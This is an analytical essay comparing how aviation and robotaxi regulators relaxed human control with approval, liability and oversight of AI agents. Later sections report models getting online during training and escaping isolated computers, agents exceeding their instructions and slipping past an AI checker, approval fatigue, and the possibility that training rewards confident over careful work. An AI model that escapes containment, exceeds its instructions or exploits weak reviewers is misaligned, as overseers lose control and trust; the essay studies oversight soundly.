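Driverless taxis already have the kind of passenger record that EHang lacks. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By October 2026 it was operating 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

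### Permission to start

Under a 1966 law, an American carmaker certifies its own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so it doesn't need a type certificate. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. When Waymo opened its service, none of the standards specified how well software had to drive, so no federal body had to judge the software first. Waymo also kept the steering wheel and pedals, so it didn't need an exemption from standards written for cars with human drivers.

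The states decide who may drive on their roads. Arizona, where Waymo started its robotaxi service, required little more than a written statement that the cars met its legal conditions. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department, and a company also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission before it can charge passengers. These permits are a form of prior approval, but the state relies heavily on the company's own account of its testing and examines the software less closely than the FAA examines a flight computer.

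Britain and the European Union require approval of the automated driving system itself. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself, and the vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to start a permit scheme for pilot passenger services before then. The EU adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, initially capped at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and let member states decide where the vehicles could operate. In October 2026 Herger listed England, France and Germany among the places where Waymo was still planning a service.

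The American rules made an early start easier, but Waymo is an American company and would probably have started at home anyway. Chinese companies also run driverless taxis, under permits that local authorities issue in advance, so prior approval need not prevent a service. Whether it does depends on how much evidence the authority requires before the first ride.

A system that lets companies start early needs good monitoring afterwards, and American monitoring is patchy. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not how far the cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), points out that other companies don't, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

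### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The approximate counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
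|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo column comes from the company's mandatory crash reports and includes crashes that other drivers caused. The human column comes from police records, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure in the last row to compensate. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even if Waymo would normally have had nine, the difference would still be about 84%.

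Waymo has an interest in the result, so an independent check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met this standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

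Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the two rates were about the same. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result.

Some critics point out that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and Hubbard's figures suggest that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty and every injury crash happened during the other half, its rate with passengers aboard would be double the average, or 1.34 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.67. The human rate is 3.77, or about 2.56 without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate with passengers would still be 48% below the uncorrected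 human rate.

Another criticism is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a car safe. The average is still the right comparison for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries. But a company that wants to meet the British standard has to compare its cars with careful and competent drivers, and there are no good mileage figures for careful drivers alone.

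The safer design of newer cars doesn't seem to explain the result either. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.

The results apply only within Waymo's operating domain. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Both comparisons exclude freeways, and none of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow. In September 2026, the company opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Because Denver gets snow, Waymo's record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how its cars will perform there in winter.

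### The 275-million-mile test

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they caused no more deaths than human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If the automated cars had no fatal crashes at all, the distance needed for 95% confidence would be

ln 20 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

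The 3/T rule applies here too, with miles in place of hours. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven only 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Waymo covered the distance by carrying passengers instead. It has said it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026.

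That does not yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's software may have been blameless both times, but the deaths still count because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one driver did nothing wrong. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and each further death adds roughly 140 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

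Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would need more than eight years to cover that distance. Software changes over that time would also make the early miles less relevant.

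### Why roads are easier than the air

Fatal crashes are much more common on roads than in the air, but that is probably not the main reason Waymo could collect this evidence. Its 275 million miles, at 25 miles per hour, amount to 11 million hours of driving. Matching the airlines' record would take about 30 million hours of flying without a fatal accident, which is only about three times as long.

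A robotaxi company can run more vehicles than an airline can. Waymo's 4,000 cars can each spend all day on the road. A fleet of 4,000 airliners would be larger than any airline's and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Less serious crashes also provide useful evidence long before fatal ones do. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so a few million miles are enough to show a large difference between its cars and human drivers. Airliners have few accidents of any kind, and many of those are little help in predicting whether an automated pilot would lose control in a storm.

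Wrongly judging the software safe would also do far more harm in airliners than in robotaxis. Suppose the software were ten times as dangerous as the humans it replaced. Over 275 million miles, robotaxis would kill about 30 people, mostly one at a time, and a regulator could stop them after the first few deaths. Over 30 million flight hours, pilotless airliners would have about 30 fatal accidents. At 2025's average of 49 deaths per fatal accident, nearly 1,500 people would die, and the first accident alone could kill more than 150.

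### Stopping at the roadside

A car in trouble can usually stop. Stopping from 25 miles per hour takes a few seconds, and once the car has pulled over it can wait for help. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition. An airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, and over an ocean the nearest one may be hours away.

A car's ability to stop changes how reliable its software has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi's software meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 hours and stops the car, and that one such stop in 10,000 leads to a death. That would be one death every 10 million hours, compared with about one every 3.7 million hours for human drivers at 25 miles per hour. If an automated pilot met situations it couldn't handle just as often, the aircraft would need another system able to find an airport and land.

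Stopping carries some risk, because another car may hit the stationary one. Waymo includes such crashes in its totals, and rear-end collisions are its weakest category. They account for 88 of its injury crashes, only 48% fewer than human drivers would have had, compared with 96% fewer for collisions at intersections. In the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, while a Waymo rear-ended another car only twice. The figures don't show how many of the Waymos had stopped unexpectedly.

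The ability to wait also makes remote staff more useful. When a Waymo encounters something confusing, it can request information about the scene from a remote worker, but the software still does the driving. A delay of several seconds matters little to a stationary car, but a remote pilot would have to help an aircraft while it was moving at hundreds of miles per hour.

Remote staff can still become a bottleneck. In 2023 the head of Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, said its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one person could handle about 33 cars, but only if their requests never overlapped. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymos asked for confirmation before crossing intersections, and because the power cut affected them at the same time, requests piled up. Stationary cars caused a traffic jam, which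 could have delayed fire engines, and the company suspended the service.

### Cruise and the school buses

A car that stopped in the wrong way helped to end Cruise's taxi service. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car's software misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

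Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Officials said Cruise had not initially shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the taxi business in December 2024. The suspension followed one crash, but Cruise's loss of credibility probably did as much damage, because a regulator that relies on a company's evidence has little reason to let it keep operating after losing trust in the company.

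California treated the failure as Cruise's own, and Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. Chinese authorities were more cautious, delaying EHang's launch after another manufacturer's aircraft crashed. But a single accident can still end a programme. Teoh and colleagues write that Cruise's crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona were enough to reduce public confidence and shut programmes down.

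Waymo's best-known failure involved school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because it could let cars pass stopped buses (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, *Assured Autonomy*, 2026). The Austin school district had complained of repeated violations, some of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. The recall was a software update, so the cars didn't have to go back to a garage.

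The fault had not shown up in crash statistics because the cars had not hit any of the children. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and still have a fault that is dangerous in a rare situation. As on the 737 MAX, every vehicle running the software had the fault. Recalls can correct such faults quickly, but only after the faults appear in traffic. Waiting for a fault to appear is much less tolerable when the first sign could be the loss of an airliner than when it is a camera recording of a car passing a bus.

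### Would passengers board?

Evidence on public acceptance of pilotless airliners comes mainly from surveys, because no airline sells pilotless flights yet. In June 2017 the bank UBS commissioned a survey of 8,000 people in the United States, Europe and Australia. RTTNews' *People Skeptical About Pilotless Planes* (2017) reports that 17% said they were likely to take a pilotless flight and 54% said they were unlikely to. People aged 45 and over were the most resistant, and those aged 25 to 34 the most willing. Labroots' *Would you feel safe to fly in a pilotless plane?* (2017) puts the share willing to fly at 27% in the United States and 13% in Germany and France.

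The World Economic Forum's *Your airplane could soon be flying itself* (2017) reports that half of the respondents said they would not buy a ticket for a pilotless flight even if it was cheaper. UBS expected full automation to cut fares by around 10%, or $30 on a $300 ticket, which is a small saving for someone who fears the flight is unsafe.

These answers are nine years old, and respondents had to imagine the aircraft, with no safety record or regulatory approval to consider. YouGov's *Future Flight Survey 2024 Report* (2024) covers a representative sample of 3,279 British adults, who were asked in March and April 2024 how open they would be to using future flight technologies once these existed. That subject is broader than airliners without pilots, so the results can't be used to update the UBS figures.

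Driverless cars let us compare what people say with what they do. In 2015, UBS found that 30% of people would be likely to ride in one. Ten years later, with robotaxis already on the streets, the American Automobile Association found that only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle and 61% would be afraid to ride in one. The surveys give no sign that years of publicity had won most people over, though their questions differ, so they don't show that trust fell.

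In a 2024 survey by the market-research company J.D. Power, about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in the technology, compared with about a fifth of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because people who are already confident are more likely to try a robotaxi. To measure the effect of the ride itself, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after it, preferably including some who would not have chosen to ride.

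Waymo's ridership doesn't prove the surveys wrong either. At two rides per customer, 1.5 million rides a month would require about 750,000 customers, or roughly 2.5% of California's adults. A taxi service can therefore grow quickly while most people refuse to use it. Surveys that find widespread reluctance are a poor guide to whether a service can start, but they may be a better guide to how large it can become.

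An airline needs many willing people on the same flight. On a route with 1,500 passengers a day, 17% of them would be 255 willing passengers, enough to fill one medium-sized airliner. On a route with 150 passengers a day, there would be only about 25, and the airline could not afford to lose the rest. Reluctance would be less of an obstacle on busy routes, where passengers could choose between flights with and without pilots. But experience with robotaxis may overstate how readily people would accept pilotless aircraft, because an anxious passenger can stop a robotaxi and get out but cannot leave an airliner in flight.

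Pedestrians share the street with robotaxis even if they never ride in one, so their acceptance matters too. The UBS survey covered only whether people would buy a ticket. After Waymos killed animals in San Francisco, residents protested, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, urged California to let communities vote on whether to allow driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

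## Approval, liability and human oversight of AI agents

A robotaxi company needs permits before it can charge passengers in California. American and European law generally require no such approval before a company uses an AI agent for ordinary coding and office work, such as rewriting software or answering email, so no authority has to accept evidence about the agent first. Contract, consumer and data-protection law still apply, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

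In practice, the user decides how much the agent may do. A coding agent typically asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can answer each request, approve a category in advance, or turn the requests off in a settings menu. Turning them off is comparable to taking a pilot out of the cockpit, which an airline can't do without a regulator's consent.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that build the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to get the state's approval before releasing a model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

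### Prescription renewals in Utah

The law is stricter about work that only licensed professionals may do. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health company, renews prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. The state has an AI office that can relax state rules for one company for a limited time while it tests a product. As announced, the trial has these conditions:

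- The system may renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but it may not start new ones. The list leaves out injections, pain medicines and drugs for attention deficit disorder.
- The patient must be in Utah.
- The system must pass doubtful cases to a doctor.
- Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.
- The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the system.

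The first three conditions amount to an operating domain, and the fourth is a fairly weak test. By the 3/T rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors for that class of drug is probably below 1.2%. Doctronic had also reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, so they differed in about four. Those cases weren't renewals, and a plan can match a doctor's and still be wrong.

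The evidence may still be enough for renewing prescriptions. A doctor has already prescribed the drug, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking it. As with Garmin's emergency landing system, the risk of using the machine has to be compared with what would happen without it.

### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act comes closer to prior approval. It attaches duties to the use rather than to the agent, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the same agent normally is not when it sorts invoices. Other high-risk uses include credit scoring, exam marking and operating critical infrastructure.

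Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test it, document it, make it keep logs and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider does the assessment itself, much as American carmakers certify their own cars. When AI forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, the outside body that checks the product generally assesses the AI too.

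These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act also requires human oversight. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is the closest the Act comes to a two-pilot rule. The Act sets no minimum for how often an overseer must catch the system's mistakes.

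### Who pays when an agent does harm

Courts have so far been unreceptive to the idea that the software itself is responsible. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

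The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Because it counts software as a product, an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective agent without proving negligence. The maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, can be liable too. A maker can also be liable for issuing a faulty update or failing to supply a necessary safety update. A court can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove.

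The directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only people can claim, not companies.

| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Gives a patient the wrong dose, causing injury | Yes |
| Deletes someone's family photos, which had no backup | Yes, for any financial loss |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Books someone an unnecessarily expensive flight | No |

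The last two are the harms that coding and office agents are most likely to cause. For these harms, the victim has to rely on a contract or national law, and software contracts often limit what the supplier must pay. The directive therefore puts more pressure on makers of medical agents than on makers of coding agents.

### Exclusions and special cover

Insurers are taking steps to exclude AI-related claims from their ordinary business policies. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to do so, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

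One large claim worries insurers less than thousands of claims with the same cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 companies use the same agent and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million because of it. The expected cost is

10,000 × 0.001 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

If the failures are independent, an insurer would pay about ten claims in a typical year and very rarely more than 20. If they all come from one fault in the shared model, the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but few insurers could survive the second. The grounding of every 737 MAX was a loss of that second kind.

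Other insurers sell cover written for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a chatbot becomes markedly less accurate than it was when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. If customers insist on such cover, insurers could impose a private form of prior approval. They would have a financial reason to judge agents accurately, but they would have no record of claims for a new agent.

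### Certificates for autonomy

An official approval scheme would have to specify what it approves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates based on how much an agent involves its user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time |
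| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences but cannot take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off important actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask for permission before each step. To get a certificate, the developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that agent in a stated environment. The certificate would become invalid if the model, tools, instructions or environment changed. Approvals for software tools used in aircraft development lapse in a similar way.

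The tests would start with the agent working alone and add more help from a user in each round until the agent succeeded often enough. They would measure the agent's ability as well as its design. If a capable agent was designed to consult its user, the tests would detect this only if the agent actually stopped and waited for an answer.

A certificate alone would also be weak evidence of safety. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money alone and another that can do so only after its user clicks "approve". The second has a lower level, but the two are about equally risky if the user always clicks. Rare breaches would be hard to find. An agent that never exceeded its level in 1,000 test tasks might still do so in 0.3% of tasks, or 30 times a day if it handled 10,000 tasks daily.

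### Examining an agent as a trainee

Another approach is to give the agent the exam that a human would have to pass. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) did this with two experimental agents, neither of them a language model, using the basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. Trainees on the course spend five months learning to control simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while the other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths mathematically.

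Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that the course keeps secret until the exam. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a certified assessor then graded each area of competence. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass.

| Agent and date of exam | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
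| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, controlling and planning | Safety |

The safety grades are revealing because the assessors noted that both agents had kept aircraft the required distance apart, which is at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers are also taught to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they say nothing more and a pilot responds late. Hawk failed to do this six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

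Counting collisions or near-misses would not have revealed this weakness. By the 3/T rule, an hour and a half without a loss of separation shows only that such losses probably happen less than twice an hour. The instructors could learn more by judging the agent's method. Hawk's developers also used the written comments to change the agent so that it would spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

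The judgements were reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by humans and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and they agreed about agents as well as they did about humans.

The exam left out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. It also comes early in a controller's training, long before a trainee handles real traffic alone. An examiner would also learn less from an agent's pass than from a person's, because a person who handles three exercises well has probably understood the principles, but an agent could handle them well and then fail in a way no trainee would.

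### Checks by the developers

Developers largely check their own work because they have no regulator to satisfy before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides its safeguards into three stages: research, use inside the company and release to the public. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts training if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

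In 35 seconds, an agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions. The 35 seconds also start only once a person or a monitoring program has noticed the problem, and noticing is also the hard part when a lone pilot falls ill in cruise.

OpenAI now monitors every internal use of a model with access to tools, and most other uses. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computers alone could not contain highly capable models.

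OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aircraft makers, by contrast, can list an engine's likely failures before they build it.

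Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

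Those redactions can be extensive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but have to trust METR on much of the evidence.

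METR also cannot stop a release, whereas the FAA could still refuse to certify the 737 MAX after delegating most of the certification plans to Boeing's staff. The wider system of AI oversight is also voluntary for now. OpenAI says it will develop standards with other leading developers "with or without government support".

### Bainbridge's ironies and Air France 447

Many of these arrangements rely on a person to step in, such as the doctor in Utah, the overseer under the AI Act or the user who clicks "approve". In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder.

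Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they can't automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without practice and someone who hasn't been controlling the process has to work out what state it is in. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

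On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, leaving the two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

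French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Automation normally flew the plane at that altitude, so they needed these skills only when something went wrong.

The accident illustrates Bainbridge's argument but doesn't show how often people fail in this way. The investigators studied 13 earlier cases in which crews lost their airspeed readings and kept control. The aircraft's design also made this crew's task harder. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft became so slow that the computers rejected the sensor readings, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

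### How closely people watch agents

The most detailed figures on how people supervise agents come from a developer, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain, Millar et al., 2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but the longest 0.1% of its working periods grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These periods have probably lengthened since, because newer models can handle much longer tasks.

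New users approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its working periods compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. The figures don't measure how many serious mistakes they missed.

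Anthropic has reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That could mean the agent nearly always asks to do something sensible, or that users have stopped reading the requests. The company also offers a mode in which another AI model checks the agent's actions instead of the user. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the checker missed 17%, or about nine.

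Such cases would be hard to catch, partly because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading an agent's requests is a different task, but harmful requests may be rarer than one in a hundred.

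### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise agents get worse at supervising them. Users have to do their own work while checking more plans, commands and explanations than they can read. After enough harmless requests, they approve without thinking, a habit called approval fatigue. They also gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the underlying work, because they do less of it themselves.

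Tired users' approvals could also make the agent worse, because developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries over careful work, which would make mistakes even harder to notice.

The evidence for these steps varies. Research on automation has long shown that people accept wrong advice from machines. Some direct evidence of skill loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the workload could have contributed to the drop. Mitchell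 and colleagues present the effect on training only as a possibility.

One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise as it works. The growing number of interruptions in Anthropic's data suggests that people do adapt somewhat. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. They reply that an explanation can be wrong and still persuade people.

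Their remedies include breaks, regular practice without AI and keeping the approver separate from anyone who benefits from the work. The most useful may be planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches all of 60 planted errors, the 3/T rule puts the miss rate below about 5%, provided real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones. Airlines do something similar when they put pilots through simulated failures, usually every six months.

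Some jobs may give the reviewer no realistic chance of preventing harm, and the reviewer might then serve mainly as someone to blame. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that making people responsible for a system when they can't prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

Gaube and colleagues also describe a slower kind of oversight, in which people study many of a system's decisions together and then retrain or redesign it. Regulators did this when they tracked engine shutdowns across fleets. Nobody has to keep pace with the agent, but the review comes too late to prevent the first harm. This kind of oversight suits mistakes that are frequent and easy to reverse better than rare disasters.

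### Relaxing approval in steps

Researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 accepted that people cannot approve every action in a long task. They proposed requiring human approval for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse, and relaxing that requirement as an agent proves reliable. They also wanted people to be able to undo an agent's actions and to stop it through controls it cannot alter.

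Regulators took the same approach when they let twin-engined airliners fly farther from land, but they could count engine shutdowns accurately. An agent's record depends on whether its reviewers notice its errors. Suppose a company will stop checking refunds once the agent's error rate is below one in 1,000. By the 3/T rule, 3,000 approved refunds with no errors would be enough if the reviewer caught every error. If the reviewer catches only 70%, the same record supports a limit of

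3 ÷ (0.7 × 3,000) ≈ 1 in 700.

With a reviewer who catches 10% of errors, the limit is one in 100. An inattentive reviewer therefore lets more errors through and also makes the agent look ready for less supervision. The company could correct for this by planting errors to measure how many the reviewer misses. It would also have to restart the count whenever the developer replaced the model, because the old record would be of a different agent.

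## What the cases predict about timelines for AI agents

Regulators, airlines and car companies have taken between one and 24 years to relax human control, and some attempts are still unfinished. The table shows the number of years from the first public demonstration to routine use.

| Step | First demonstration | First approval | Routine use | Years | What decided the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
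| Automatic landing in thick fog | 1950 | 1972 | 1972 | 22 | Evidence, and the backup equipment it required |
| Two-person jet crews | 1965 | 1965 | 1989 on the largest jets | 24 | Union agreements and the cost of replacing old cockpits |
| Twin-engined airliners far from an airport | 1977, Caribbean | 1985, Atlantic | 1988, 180-minute limit | 11 | A rule that stood until engines had a service record |
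| Garmin Autoland | 2019 | 2020 | Emergencies only | 1 | The likely alternative was a crash |
| Waymo's robotaxis | 2015 | Written statement in Arizona | 2020 | 5 | Capability, and the company's own view of its evidence |
| EHang's two-seater | By 2021 | 2023 | Not yet | At least 5 so far | Final permission to sell tickets |
| Reliable's Caravan | 2023 | None | Not yet | 3 so far | Evidence about failures with no pilot aboard |
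| One-pilot cruise | Simulators only | None | Not yet | n/a | No proven substitute for the second pilot |

Five of the steps are complete (counting Autoland's approval as the end), and they took 1, 5, 11, 22 and 24 years. Even if someone had drawn these five at random from all such steps, they would say little about the typical delay. Each has an even chance of falling above the true median, so the chance that the median lies somewhere between the shortest and the longest is

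1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 94%.

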